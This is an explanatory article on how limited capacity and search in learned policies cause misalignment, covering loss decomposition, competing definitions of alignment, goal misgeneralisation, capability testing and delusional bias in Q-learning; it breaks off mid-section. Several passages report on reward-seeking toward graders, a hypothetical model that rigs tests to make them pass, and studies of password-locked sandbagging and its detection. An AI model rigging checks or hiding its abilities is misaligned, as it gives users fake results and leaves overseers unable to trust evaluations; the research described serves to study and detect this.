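# How the computational and architectural limits of learned policies cause misalignment with the intended objective

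## The intended objective, the training process and the learned policy

A machine-learning system can fail to do what its designer wanted even when the designer stated the objective correctly. The system may have too few adjustable numbers to represent the wanted behaviour, it may compare too few options before it acts, or its internal structure may make that behaviour impossible. AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, more often starts from the worry that people write down the wrong objective. The two problems are easy to confuse because in both cases an observer sees the system do something nobody asked for.

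For example, a company may want an email filter to put junk mail in the junk folder and deliver everything else to the inbox. This is the *intended objective*. A computer cannot measure this directly, so the engineers collect a million old messages, label as junk every message that a user reported, and score each candidate filter by how often it agrees with the labels. That score is the *specified objective*. It already differs from the intended objective because some people report newsletters they signed up for, since reporting is quicker than unsubscribing.

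The finished filter must also classify new mail. Suppose it adds up a weight for each word in a message and sends the message to junk when the total passes a threshold. "Your account is closed, not hacked" and "Your account is hacked, not closed" contain the same words, so they get the same total whatever the weights are. If one is genuine and the other is a fraud, the filter gets one of them wrong. More accurate marks would fix the errors with newsletters but not this one.

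The filter is a *policy*, a trained rule that turns inputs into outputs such as labels, words or moves in a game. In 2018, DeepMind's safety researchers made the same distinctions using the terms ideal, design and revealed specification, which Analytics India Magazine described as the wishes, the blueprint and the behaviour. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) had already built the distinction into a set of small test environments for learning agents in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. Each environment has a reward that the agent observes and a hidden performance function that measures the behaviour the designers want. The researchers class a problem as one of specification if the two functions differ, and as one of robustness if they are the same but the agent still behaves badly. A policy that is too limited for a well-stated task is therefore a robustness problem.

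### Training selects policies by their results

Ringer points out in *Models Don't "Get Reward"* that a model trained with the usual reinforcement learning procedure never receives the reward, although people often say that it "gets" reward, as a dog gets a biscuit for sitting. The model acts through a batch of episodes, and a reward function then scores what happened. Gradient descent, which adjusts the model's parameters to improve the score, makes the high-scoring actions more likely next time. Ringer compares this to asking a hundred dogs to sit and breeding only from those that do, which eventually produces a dog that sits on command without any dog having been given a biscuit.

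A *selector* is anything that chooses among policies by their results. Gradient descent, natural selection, and an engineer who compares five versions and ships the best are all selectors. A selector acts on behaviour in the cases it scores, and quite different rules can produce the same behaviour in those cases. Ringer gives the example of an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun, rewarding it for reaching a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to the left, the agent still went right. "Go to the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward throughout training, so the scores did not favour the rule the researchers intended. "Go right" was a *proxy*, a quantity that correlates with the objective in training and that the policy pursues instead.

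In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues more generally that selecting for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, so training that selects for X does not necessarily produce a policy that pursues X. Evolution, for example, selected for genetic fitness but produced people who mostly do not aim at it. Turner restricts the essay to methods that adjust a policy directly from scores, without a model of the environment, and allows that reward can become an agent's target.

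Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can make a model favor its grader's preferences over those of its users or developers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Apollo Research and OpenAI, 2026) took versions of one OpenAI model from successive stages of reinforcement learning and trained each on documents stating that its grader preferred one thing and its users or developers preferred another. Later versions sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same test on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Two models are limited evidence, but the results suggest that the effect depends on the model and its training.

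In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris state the underlying principle without reference to goals: a pattern of computation gains influence over a model's behaviour to the extent that the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen that pattern. They do not expect training to arrive at the best-scoring behaviour, because it stops at some point and cannot reinforce an action that the model never tried.

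### What a policy can express

Training can only select from the policies that a model's *architecture* can express. The architecture is the model's fixed layout, meaning the form its input takes, the number of layers of computation, and how its parts connect. Training sets the *parameters*, the adjustable numbers within that layout. The *policy class* is the set of all policies that an architecture can express, under any setting of its parameters. The *best expressible policy* is the one in this class that scores highest on the objective. The word-counting filter's policy class contains every possible assignment of weights to words, and none of these assignments separates the two messages about the account.

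*Capacity* is how rich the policy class is, and the usual rough measure is the number of parameters. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, a review of learning theory by Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes a plain neural network by its width W, the number of units in its widest hidden layer, and its depth L, the number of layers of weights. With d inputs, one output and every hidden layer at full width, the network has (L − 2)W² + LW + Wd + 1 parameters. For a single input, a network of width 3 and depth 2 has 10 parameters, and one of width 1,000 and depth 10 has about 8 million. The count can mislead, though, because a word-counting filter cannot detect word order even with a million weights.

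Classical theorems show that a wide enough network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes. Jiao and colleagues note that those theorems do not indicate how wide the network must be, but later results relate error to network size. For deep networks with d inputs, approximating functions that have s bounded derivatives, one guarantee is that the error shrinks in proportion to the number of parameters raised to the power −s/d, ignoring logarithmic factors. With s = 1 and d = 10, halving the error on that guarantee takes about a thousand times as many parameters. Functions that satisfy a certain condition on their frequencies are far easier to approximate, because the exponent does not depend on the number of inputs. Any fixed network therefore leaves some functions out of reach, and how much it leaves out depends heavily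 on the task.

Capacity is separate from *search*, which means comparing possible actions or plans before acting. The email filter does no search, but a chess program does a lot of it. It tries a move, tries the replies, scores the resulting positions and keeps the best line. Search can happen inside a trained model or in a program wrapped around it. Gradient descent also searches, but over parameter settings, and it usually finishes before the policy is used.

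A *learned optimiser* is a model that has learned to do its own search. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls this a mesa-optimizer and requires that the model internally search through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on some objective represented inside it. Behaviour alone doesn't show whether a model does this. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without running any search, because its designer did the searching. Most image classifiers resemble the bottle cap in this respect. If a model does search, the goal it searches by is its *internal objective*. Training shapes that goal, but no programmer writes it down, and a small model may have room only for an approximate version of the specified goal.

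### Three sources of excess loss

Learning theory has a standard way to account for the distance between a trained policy and an ideal one. A loss is a number that is lower for better answers. Write L(f) for the expected loss of a policy f, averaged over all the cases it might meet and not just those in the training data. Four policies matter:

- O, the optimal policy among all possible ones, expressible or not;
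- B, the best expressible policy;
- S, the member of the policy class with the lowest loss on the training sample;
- T, the policy that training actually returns.

The excess loss of the trained policy then splits into three parts:

L(T) − L(O) = [L(B) − L(O)] + [L(S) − L(B)] + [L(T) − L(S)]

The first bracket is the *approximation error*, the loss that remains even with unlimited data and perfect training because the policy class is limited. The second is the *estimation error*, which comes from choosing a policy on a finite sample. The third is the *optimisation error*, which comes from training that stops before it reaches S.

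*The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (Bottou and Bousquet, 2007) introduced this form of the split by adding the third term to an older division into approximation and estimation error. Each term is an average over random draws of the training set. Bottou and Bousquet studied how the terms trade off. A larger policy class lowers the approximation error, but it raises the estimation error for a given amount of data and takes longer to train. When computing time is the scarce resource, it can be better to optimise roughly and use the time saved to process more examples. A designer with limited data and computing time therefore accepts some error of each kind on purpose.

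In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) apply the split to alignment. They use the term *Objective Satisfaction Assumption* for the belief that training produces a model that satisfies its specified objective. Formally, the assumption is that T minimises L over all possible functions, so that the excess loss is zero. They argue that this practically never holds, because real models are finite, data are limited and training stops early. They treat the gap between the specified and the intended objective as a separate problem that would remain even if the assumption held. These points are hard to dispute, but their larger argument that such errors lead to loss of control over advanced AI needs much more support.

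Maier and colleagues report that the whole shortfall of T from O is sometimes called "inner misalignment", citing Hubinger and colleagues. But Hubinger and colleagues apply the idea of inner alignment only to learned optimisers, where the gap is between the specified objective and the internal one. An email filter that misses some junk would be misaligned in the broader sense, but the narrower sense does not apply to it because it has no internal objective.

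A small example shows the three terms at work. Let x be a number drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, let the right answer be y = x², and let the loss be the squared error. The policy class contains only straight lines, a + bx. For such a line the expected loss works out as

L = 4/45 + (a − 1/3)² + b²/3

The last two terms vanish when a = 1/3 and b = 0, so the best line is the constant 1/3. Its mean squared error of 4/45, about 0.089, is the approximation error, and collecting more data does not reduce it. The objective was stated correctly and the right answer depends only on x, yet the best policy in the class ignores x completely. Adding an x² term to the policy class would bring the approximation error to zero.

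Now suppose the training sample is tiny and unlucky, with three points at x = 0, 0.5 and 1. The line that fits them best is x − 1/12. If training starts from a = b = 0 and stops after one step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.4, it returns the line 1/3 + 0.3x.

| Policy | Formula | Loss on the three points | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| O, optimal | x² | 0 | 0 |
| B, best expressible | 1/3 | 0.188 | 0.089 |
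| S, best on the sample | x − 1/12 | 0.014 | 0.596 |
| T, returned by training | 1/3 + 0.3x | 0.100 | 0.119 |

The approximation error is 0.089, the estimation error 0.507 and the optimisation error −0.477, which add up to 0.119. The optimisation error is negative because training stopped well short of the best fit to a misleading sample, which lowered the expected loss. Maier and colleagues state that none of the three terms can be negative, but this is wrong for the optimisation error when it is measured on expected loss, as they do. Jiao and colleagues measure it on the training sample, where it cannot be negative, but the three terms then add up to an upper bound on the excess loss instead of its exact value. The correction barely weakens the case against the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, because the total excess can never be negative and is zero only if T does as well as O.

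Maier and colleagues also consider estimation error more consequential than approximation or optimisation error, because a finite sample changes the objective used in training, while the other two only limit how closely a model can approach the optimum. The straight-line example gives some reason to doubt that ranking. The objective there is exactly right, but the limit on the policy class still turns a rule that depends on x into one that does not.

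Misalignment caused by a policy's limits therefore comes from approximation error and limited search. The two overlap. A chess program that looks three moves ahead is, as a whole, a fixed rule from positions to moves, so whatever it loses by not looking further counts as approximation error for that rule. Treating search separately is still useful in practice, because an operator can often let a finished system search for longer without changing its parameters, whereas adding a missing x² term requires a new architecture. Estimation error, which caused the failure in CoinRun, is relevant only where it interacts with these limits, as when a model with little spare capacity learns whichever cue in its data takes the least capacity to represent.

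## When a limitation counts as misalignment

Splitting the excess loss shows where a policy falls short, but not whether the shortfall is misalignment. Suppose a translation program is too small to store an idiom and therefore mistranslates it. Some researchers would call the program misaligned, because its users wanted a correct translation. Others would say it just isn't very good at translating. The distinction matters because it affects which fix to try. A larger model or a longer search usually helps a policy that cannot do its task, but it can do harm if the policy is already good at the wrong task.

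### Definitions by intent, by ability and by result

Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, calls an AI system aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. He compares it to a human assistant who tries their hardest but buys apples for an employer who prefers oranges. The assistant is still aligned, because they were trying to get what the employer wanted. Better knowledge would make the assistant more useful but not more aligned. Christiano uses this definition because he considers the problems it leaves out much less urgent and expects them to need different techniques. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he called this property *intent alignment*.

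Christiano admits that the definition is extremely imprecise, partly because it is unclear what "trying" means for an AI system. He adds that the question may be meaningless for a very weak system, such as an assistant that cannot recognise the person it works for. A false belief about what the user wants is also hard to separate from a wrong goal. For example, a program might infer a user's preferences from a faulty theory of human behaviour and end up doing things the user hates. An observer could describe it as trying to help and failing, or as competently pursuing something else.

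OpenAI's researchers wanted a definition they could test. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), their paper on the code-writing model Codex, has an appendix that counts a model as misaligned if it outputs B where the user would prefer A, and it is capable of two things:

- outputting A instead;
- distinguishing situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B.

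"Capable" here includes abilities that the model does not normally show. A model counts as capable if someone can bring out the behaviour by rewording the prompt, by *fine-tuning* the model (training it further) on far less data than the original training used, or by some other method that draws on an existing ability. It also counts if it can do another task that requires the same ability. The researchers wanted to detect problems that will not improve, or may get worse, as models become more capable. They offer these conditions as sufficient for misalignment and say in a footnote that the definition has various problems. If the conditions are also treated as necessary, the definition becomes capability-relative, and a model that could not have done better is not misaligned.

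To apply the conditions, the researchers gave Codex 158 programming problems, each preceded by three correct solved examples, three subtly wrong ones, or none. Codex wrote worse code after the faulty examples, and the gap grew with model size. An instruction to write correct code helped only a little. Its better code after correct examples showed that it met the condition of being able to do better. The evidence for the other condition, that it could detect the instruction, is weaker because the researchers assumed that a little fine-tuning would teach it to do so. The failure would instead be an inability if the faulty examples were so unfamiliar that they confused the model, but the researchers thought this unlikely because the public code in its training data contains plenty of similar bugs.

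In the broad sense that Maier and colleagues report, "inner misalignment" is any shortfall from the best possible function, so every image that a classifier gets wrong is a small case of it. They justify this breadth by arguing that, without a mathematical description of an error, nobody can tell in advance whether strong optimisation will make it harmful. The disadvantage is that the same term covers both a translation model that lacks an idiom and one that has learned to insert advertisements. The term still excludes a policy that scores perfectly on a badly chosen reward, because they measure the shortfall against the specified objective.

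### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

A fourth definition is based on the goal inferred from a policy's behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) define *goal misgeneralisation* as an agent earning low reward in new conditions because it still acts capably but appears to optimise something other than the intended reward. Their best-known example is the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin to the end of the level. In another experiment, they rewarded an agent for opening chests in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where opening a chest used up a key. When they tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. They classify cases where an agent instead dies or gets stuck as failures of capability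 generalisation.

Their formal version compares two explanations of the path τ that a policy takes. One explanation is that the policy is an agent with some goal R, and the other is that it is a "device" d, a fixed rule without a goal. Each goal and each device has a prior weight η:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over goals

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over devices

A policy has misgeneralised its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agent exceeds p_device on average over the paths it takes there.

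For example, suppose a path consists of ten choices between left and right. The coin is on the left, and the policy goes right every time. Suppose also that the candidate goals are the coin and the right-hand end, weighted equally, and that an agent moves towards its goal with probability 0.9 at each choice. Then p_agent is ½ × 0.1¹⁰ + ½ × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.17. If the only device considered moves at random, p_device is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, so the policy counts as goal-directed. But if a quarter of the device weight goes to a rule that always moves right, p_device rises to about 0.25, and the same path no longer counts as goal-directed. The result therefore depends on which simple rules the observer considers in advance. A policy that also dodges enemies and obstacles, as the CoinRun agent did, is harder to explain as a simple rule.

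*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) adds the condition that the model must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. The paper provisionally counts a model as capable of a task if tuning it to do the task is quick compared with learning the task from scratch. In one example, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the researchers paired it with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following and collected more and more negative reward. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. The paper classes the first failure as goal misgeneralisation and the second as capability misgeneralisation.

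They found a similar failure in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Its prompt contained ten worked examples in which it had to ask the user for two unknown values before evaluating an expression. When told to evaluate 6 + 2, it asked, "What's 6?" Once it had an answer, it added the numbers correctly, so the problem was not arithmetic.

Neither definition requires the model to represent a goal internally, so goal misgeneralisation covers more systems than inner misalignment as Hubinger and colleagues define it. Researchers usually contrast goal misgeneralisation with goal misspecification, in which the training objective is wrong. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes the same distinction and notes that both problems can occur in the same system.

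One reason to separate a wrong goal from incompetence is that a wrong goal can do more harm. In the experiment with the spheres, doing nothing or acting randomly would usually have earned a reward of 0 or 1, much better than following the wrong bot. The remedies also differ. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans using learned models of how the world changes and of reward. Improving the model of the world would probably make the policy more competent, but if the reward model is biased, the same improvement could make the policy better at planning towards the wrong goal.

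A lack of capacity does not seem to explain these failures. Langosco and colleagues found that CoinRun agents generalised much better when just 2% of training levels had a randomly placed coin, so the policy class contained policies that seek the coin. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while avoiding monsters, using shields for protection. After training on episodes of 25 steps, the agent kept collecting shields after it had destroyed all the monsters. Training on episodes of 100 steps fixed this.

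Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour proxies that are simpler for the model than the intended objective, so a policy's limits may affect which wrong goal it learns. Limits can also distort a goal directly. Hubinger and colleagues use *approximate alignment* for a learned optimiser whose internal objective differs slightly from the specified one because the network cannot represent the specified one exactly, and they do not count this as full alignment. A learned optimiser that has the right objective but makes mistakes is still aligned in their terms. They explicitly exclude it from *suboptimality alignment*, their name for a misaligned model that behaves well only because of some defect. A shortage of capacity can therefore cause misalignment in their sense if it distorts the goal, but only mistakes if it degrades the planning.

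### The definitions applied to four cases

The definitions give different verdicts on these cases:

- A chess model draws a won game because it stops searching too soon.
- A language model cannot write the program a user asked for, so it rigs the tests to make them pass.
- A small classifier ignores rare cases because it has no capacity to spare for them.
- A designer rewards an agent for curiosity because it plans too badly to find a distant payoff by itself.

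| Case | Intent | Capability-relative | Broad | Competent pursuit of a wrong goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess model | Aligned, if it is trying to win | Aligned, unless a longer search counts as bringing out an existing ability | Misaligned | No |
| Cheating model | Misaligned, if it is trying to pass the tests and not to help | Misaligned, if it could have admitted failure and could tell that the user would prefer this | Misaligned, if the specified objective penalises cheating | Depends on whether the intended goal was a working program or an honest attempt |
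| Small classifier | Probably no meaningful answer | Aligned, if it is too small to do better | Misaligned | No |
| Curious agent | Depends on whether the designer's wish is for exploration or for the payoff | Misaligned only where it could have reached the payoff and explored instead | Misaligned, though perhaps less than without the curiosity | Only where exploring stops earning the intended reward |

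The classifier shows how much the broad definition differs from the others. The broad definition measures the classifier against an ideal function, whether or not the classifier could have done better. This helps someone who needs to know how often the system will fail, but it does not show whether the system has any flaw other than its size.

The cheating model is harder to classify because it cannot write the program and also hides this. A user would presumably prefer a working program to an admission of failure, and an admission to a fake success. Under the capability-relative definition, an output is misaligned if the model could have produced one the user would prefer. The model could have admitted failure, so its cheating is misaligned. Shah and colleagues instead require that the model be able to achieve the intended goal. If that goal is a working program, the case falls outside their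 definition. The capability-relative definition seems better here, since the model's inability to write the program does not explain why it rigged the tests.

If training rewarded the rigged tests, the cheating may be the best policy under the specified objective. Maier and colleagues would then treat the problem as a fault in the objective.

The curious agent is a hard case for the intent definition. The designer wants the agent to explore, but only as a means to the payoff. An agent that tries to reach the payoff directly looks better aligned but may serve the designer worse, because it plans badly. The difference in goals becomes harmful if the curious agent later learns to plan well or moves to an environment where exploring wastes time.

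### Testing what a model can do

To apply most of these definitions, an evaluator needs to know what a policy could have done. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Their example is a person who can distinguish Ming vases from forgeries but may still get one wrong in a badly lit room. Similarly, a language model may fail at a task it is capable of because of the prompt or the method of choosing output words. A correct answer doesn't prove that a model has a capability either. If a user tells a model to answer 57 to everything and then asks for 23 + 34, the model gives the right answer without adding.

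An evaluator must also decide which features belong to the model and which belong to the test conditions. Harding and Sharadin suggest treating anything that stays fixed across all evaluations as part of the model. Under this rule, a chess program that always looks three moves ahead could not have found a win five moves away. If its operators vary the depth from test to test, the depth is a test condition, and the same program could have found the win. The rule makes verdicts consistent, but it makes them depend on how people choose to run tests.

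Fine-tuning causes a similar problem. A few examples may bring out an existing ability or teach a new one, and neither "quickly" nor "a much smaller quantity of data" sets a threshold between the two. With enough further training, a network might learn almost any behaviour that its architecture can express, so "it could have done otherwise" would describe the policy class rather than the trained policy.

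A model's measured ability also depends on how much computing it is allowed to use. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 leading language models on seven benchmarks. On the five benchmarks in its main experiment, the limit was between 5 million and 30 million tokens (pieces of text) per attempt, ten to a thousand times the usual amount. The models could also summarise earlier work to make room for more and submit revised answers. Larger budgets substantially improved performance in several areas, including mathematics and cybersecurity. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, so tests with a small fixed budget may increasingly understate what models can do.

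In one condition, McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each submission was correct, which helped most on difficult expert questions and software engineering tasks. A model that succeeds on its tenth attempt with such feedback has not shown that it could have chosen the right answer for a user who cannot provide that feedback. Their main experiment gave the model no feedback, which is closer to that user's situation.

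A *scaffold* is the program around a model, which can supply tools and organise the model's work. Published scores mix what the model can do with what the scaffold lets it do, so *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compares three scaffolds across five models on the same tasks. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities is a claim about a test configuration unless it explains how the evaluators elicited those capabilities. The same is true of a claim that a model cannot do something. Reliable success is good evidence of ability, but repeated failure may only mean that nobody has found the right conditions.

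The problem is worse if a model conceals what it can do, which is called *sandbagging*. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), one team prepared five models, some of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. A second team, which didn't know which models these were, classified only one of the five correctly at first, and two when it was allowed to train them. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. However, it sometimes improved the ordinary models too, so improvement after light training does not prove that a model was sandbagging. The researchers also warn that models with a password may be easier to restore than models that sandbag for other reasons.

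Psychologists use multiple-choice tests to detect people who feign an impairment. Someone who does not know the answers should score near chance, so a much lower score suggests that they know the right answers and are avoiding them. On 100 questions with four options each, a person who guesses will get 10 or fewer right about once in 7,000 tests. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this test on small language models that were told to underperform, and found that they favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding right answers. If the right answers are evenly spread, a model that always picks option B scores about 25, the same as a model that does not know the answers.

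Looking inside the model helps only partly. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that detectors based on a model's internal activity vary from model to model and generalise poorly between types of deception.

These difficulties mostly concern what a particular trained model can do. Researchers can sometimes prove a limit of the architecture without testing behaviour. For example, no prompt or fine-tuning could make the word-counting email filter separate the two messages about the account.

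### Usage from here on

From here on, *misalignment* means a persistent gap between what a policy does and the intended objective, whatever the cause. This is close to the broad definition, but the gap is measured against what the designer wants rather than the training loss or reward.

An *inability* means that no setting of the parameters produces the wanted behaviour, or that a particular trained policy fails to produce it even with a stated amount of prompting, fine-tuning and computing. A policy has a *wrong aim* when it competently pursues something other than the intended objective, whether or not it represents that other goal internally. The same policy can have both, and an inability can cause a wrong aim. For example, a network that can represent only a simplified version of the intended objective may pursue that version instead.

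## Reinforcement learning when the best behaviour cannot be expressed

A limited policy class can change which behaviour is best, even when the objective is exactly right. A standard textbook example is a corridor of three cells with a goal at the right-hand end. The agent starts in the leftmost cell and chooses left or right at each step. Every step gives a reward of −1, so the objective is to reach the goal quickly. Choosing left in the first cell wastes a step. In the middle cell, choosing right moves the agent left and choosing left moves it right.

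An agent that can see which cell it is in chooses right, left, right and finishes with a total reward of −3. If the three cells look identical to the agent and it has no memory, its policy is a single number, the probability p of choosing right, which is the same in every cell.

### One probability for three cells

Let v₁, v₂ and v₃ be the expected total reward from the first, middle and last cell onwards. Each step costs 1 and leads to another cell with a probability that depends on p:

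v₁ = −1 + p v₂ + (1 − p) v₁

v₂ = −1 + p v₁ + (1 − p) v₃

v₃ = −1 + (1 − p) v₂

The first equation simplifies to v₁ = v₂ − 1/p. Substituting this and the third equation into the second gives v₂ = −(3 − p)/(p(1 − p)). The value of the policy from the start is therefore

v(p) = v₁ = −(4 − 2p)/(p(1 − p))

The derivative is zero when p² − 4p + 2 = 0, and the only solution between 0 and 1 is p = 2 − √2, or about 0.59.

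| Policy | Expected total reward |
|---|---|
| Sees the cells: right, left, right | −3 |
| p = 0.59 (best) | −11.7 |
| p = 0.5 | −12 |
| p = 0.95 | −44.2 |
| p = 0.05 | −82.1 |
| p = 0 or p = 1 | Never reaches the goal |

An agent that always chooses left stays in the first cell, and one that always chooses right moves back and forth between the first two. An agent that can't see which cell it is in therefore needs some randomness to reach the goal. If it could see the cell, a fixed rule would be best and randomness would only waste steps.

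In the middle cell, the best expressible policy takes the wrong action 59% of the time. No policy in its class does better overall, but someone who watched only that cell might think the agent was trying to get back to the start. The difference of about 8.7 between −3 and −11.7 is approximation error.

The learning method can make things worse. Many methods estimate the value of each action, usually take the one with the highest estimate, and occasionally pick at random to explore. If the agent picks at random on 10% of steps, p can only be 0.95, which takes about 44 steps on average, or 0.05, which takes about 82. A *policy-gradient* method adjusts the probabilities of the actions directly, so p can settle near 0.59.

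### Values from policies that do not exist

*Q-learning* is a widely used method that estimates the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible. After a step from s to s′ that earns reward r, it moves Q(s, a) towards the target

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and γ is the *discount factor*, a number from 0 to 1 that determines how much later rewards count. This update is called a *backup* because it passes value back from a later state to an earlier one.

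In a small problem, the program can keep a table with a separate value estimate for every state and action. Larger problems need a function with fewer parameters than the table has entries, so an update in one state also shifts the estimates in others. The trained agent follows the *greedy policy*, which takes the action with the highest estimate in each state. Because the estimates share parameters, some combinations of choices across states may be impossible.

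*Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration* (Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier, 2018) showed that Q-learning can learn from the value of a policy that the agent is unable to follow. The paper calls this error *delusional bias*. It occurs because each backup picks the best action in the next state separately, without checking whether any one policy the agent can represent makes all of these choices.

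Their simplest example has four states in a row and two actions, here called "advance" and "exit". Advancing moves the agent to the next state, and advancing from state 4 pays 2 and ends the episode. Exiting from states 2, 3 or 4 ends the episode and pays nothing. Exiting from state 1 pays 0.3 and usually ends the episode, but has a 10% chance of moving the agent to state 4 instead. Rewards are not discounted. The best unrestricted policy always advances and earns 2.

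The approximator has only two weights, w₁ and w₂. The table shows how it estimates each action's value and what the greedy policy does under two settings of these weights.

| State | Exit | Advance | Choice at (−2, 0.5) | Choice at (−0.235, 0.279) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | w₂ | 0.8w₁ | Exit | Exit |
| 2 | 0 | 0.8w₁ | Exit | Exit |
| 3 | 0 | −w₁ | Advance | Advance |
| 4 | w₂ | −w₁ | Advance (2 against 0.5) | Exit (0.279 against 0.235) |

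The greedy policy advances from state 2 only if w₁ is positive, and from state 3 only if w₁ is negative. No value of w₁ meets both conditions, so the agent can't walk the whole row. Its best policy is to exit from state 1 and advance if it lands in state 4. The weights (−2, 0.5) produce this policy, which is worth 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5.

Q-learning does not find it. Suppose the training data come from an agent that takes each action half the time. For every visit to state 1 there are then 0.5 visits to state 2, 0.25 to state 3 and 0.175 to state 4. The weights stop changing on average when the updates cancel out:

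0.5(0.3 + 0.1w₂ − w₂) − 0.0875w₂ = 0

0.4(0 − 0.8w₁) + 0.2(−w₁ − 0.8w₁) − 0.125(w₂ + w₁) − 0.0875(2 + w₁) = 0

The first equation gives w₂ ≈ 0.279, and the second then gives w₁ ≈ −0.235. With these weights the agent exits from state 4 and gives up the reward of 2, so its policy has a value of only 0.3.

The problem comes from the second term of the second equation, the update for advancing from state 2. Its target is −w₁, the value of advancing from state 3, which is positive only while w₁ is negative. But raising the estimate for state 2 towards that target requires increasing w₁, which lowers the estimates for advancing from states 3 and 4. Without this update, the weights settle near (−0.43, 0.29) and the agent advances from state 4, as the best expressible policy does.

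The limited class therefore loses 1.5 of the original 2, and the learning rule loses another 0.2. More data would not recover the 0.2, because the weights have already converged. Lu and colleagues argue that a larger network does not solve the problem in general either, since any fixed architecture rules out some combinations of choices. In a small enough problem, though, a network could express every combination that matters.

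Delusional bias can also make an agent overestimate what it can achieve. If the program trains on batches from state 4, then 3, 2 and 1, it can end up valuing the first advance at 2, which no expressible policy earns. In other examples, the weights grow without limit. Lu and colleagues also describe a "discounting paradox", in which an agent does better on the intended objective after training with a discount factor different from the objective's. In one extreme case, training with γ = 0, which ignores all future reward, produced a better policy than training with γ = 1, even though the test used γ = 1.

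### Keeping the choices consistent

As a remedy, Lu and colleagues propose recording which choices each value depends on. Their algorithm keeps several values for each state and action instead of one. Each value has an *information set*, which is the set of parameter settings under which the agent would make the choices that justify the value. When the algorithm combines values from different states, it intersects their information sets and discards the combination if no parameter setting remains.

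In the four-state example, advancing from state 3 is worth 2 if the agent also advances from state 4. The information set for this value contains only settings with w₁ below zero. The algorithm backs up the value and its information set to state 2, but advancing from there requires w₁ above zero. The intersection is therefore empty, and the algorithm drops the value before it reaches state 1. Advancing from state 1 is then worth 0, while exiting is worth 0.5 if the agent advances from state 4. That condition is compatible with exiting from state 1, so the algorithm finds the best expressible policy.

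Lu and colleagues prove that the method always does this when it stores its values in tables. They also tested it on small grids where the agent earned 10 per step for staying in the far corner and less for staying in either of two nearer corners. The approximator used random features, four for a 4 × 4 grid and five for a 5 × 5 grid. The standard methods produced policies with zero value in 9 of 10 trials on the smaller grid and in all 10 on the larger one. The consistent methods found policies nearly as good as the unrestricted optimum, which shows that the approximator could express good policies.

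Keeping every information set is impractical in large problems, and checking consistency exactly is computationally hard for neural networks. *ConQUR* (Su, Ooi et al., 2020) therefore adds a penalty for inconsistency to the training loss. Suppose an earlier target assumed the agent would go left in some state, but the network now assigns a value of 3 to left and 5 to right. The penalty for that state is the difference, 2, multiplied by a weight λ. The full method also trains several networks using targets that assume different action choices, and keeps the more promising networks.

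They first tested the penalty alone on 19 Atari games, using *deep Q-networks* (DQN), which are neural networks trained by Q-learning. With λ fixed at 0.5, the penalty improved the score in 11 games. When they used the best of five λ values for each game, it improved the score in 16, but choosing λ after seeing the scores favours the method.

They then ran the full method on 59 games. They started from trained networks and retrained only the last layer, using 4 million further frames of play compared with 200 million in the original training. The average score rose by 189%. A few games account for much of this: the score in Venture was 35 times higher, and the score in Elevator Action 23 times higher. A fairer comparison is with a version that also trained several networks but had no consistency penalty:

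| Change in score against the version without the penalty | Games |
|---|---|
| Gain of at least 10% | 16 |
| Gain of 1–10% | 19 |
| Within 1% either way | 16 |
| Loss of more than 1% | 8 |

Su and colleagues take these gains as evidence that delusional bias occurs in practice. Because they froze the earlier layers, the gains can't come from better features. But such a penalty might also help by stabilizing training, so the results don't show how much of the gain comes from removing the bias. Su and colleagues note that the bias may not arise in policy-gradient methods, which do not back up a maximum over actions.

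### Which states bear the error

When an approximator can't be right everywhere, training has to trade accuracy in some states against accuracy in others. The usual measure of error in estimated values is

VE = Σ μ(s) [v(s) − v̂(s)]², summed over states

Here v(s) is the true value of state s under the current policy, v̂(s) is the estimate, and μ(s) is the weight on that state, usually the fraction of time the agent spends there.

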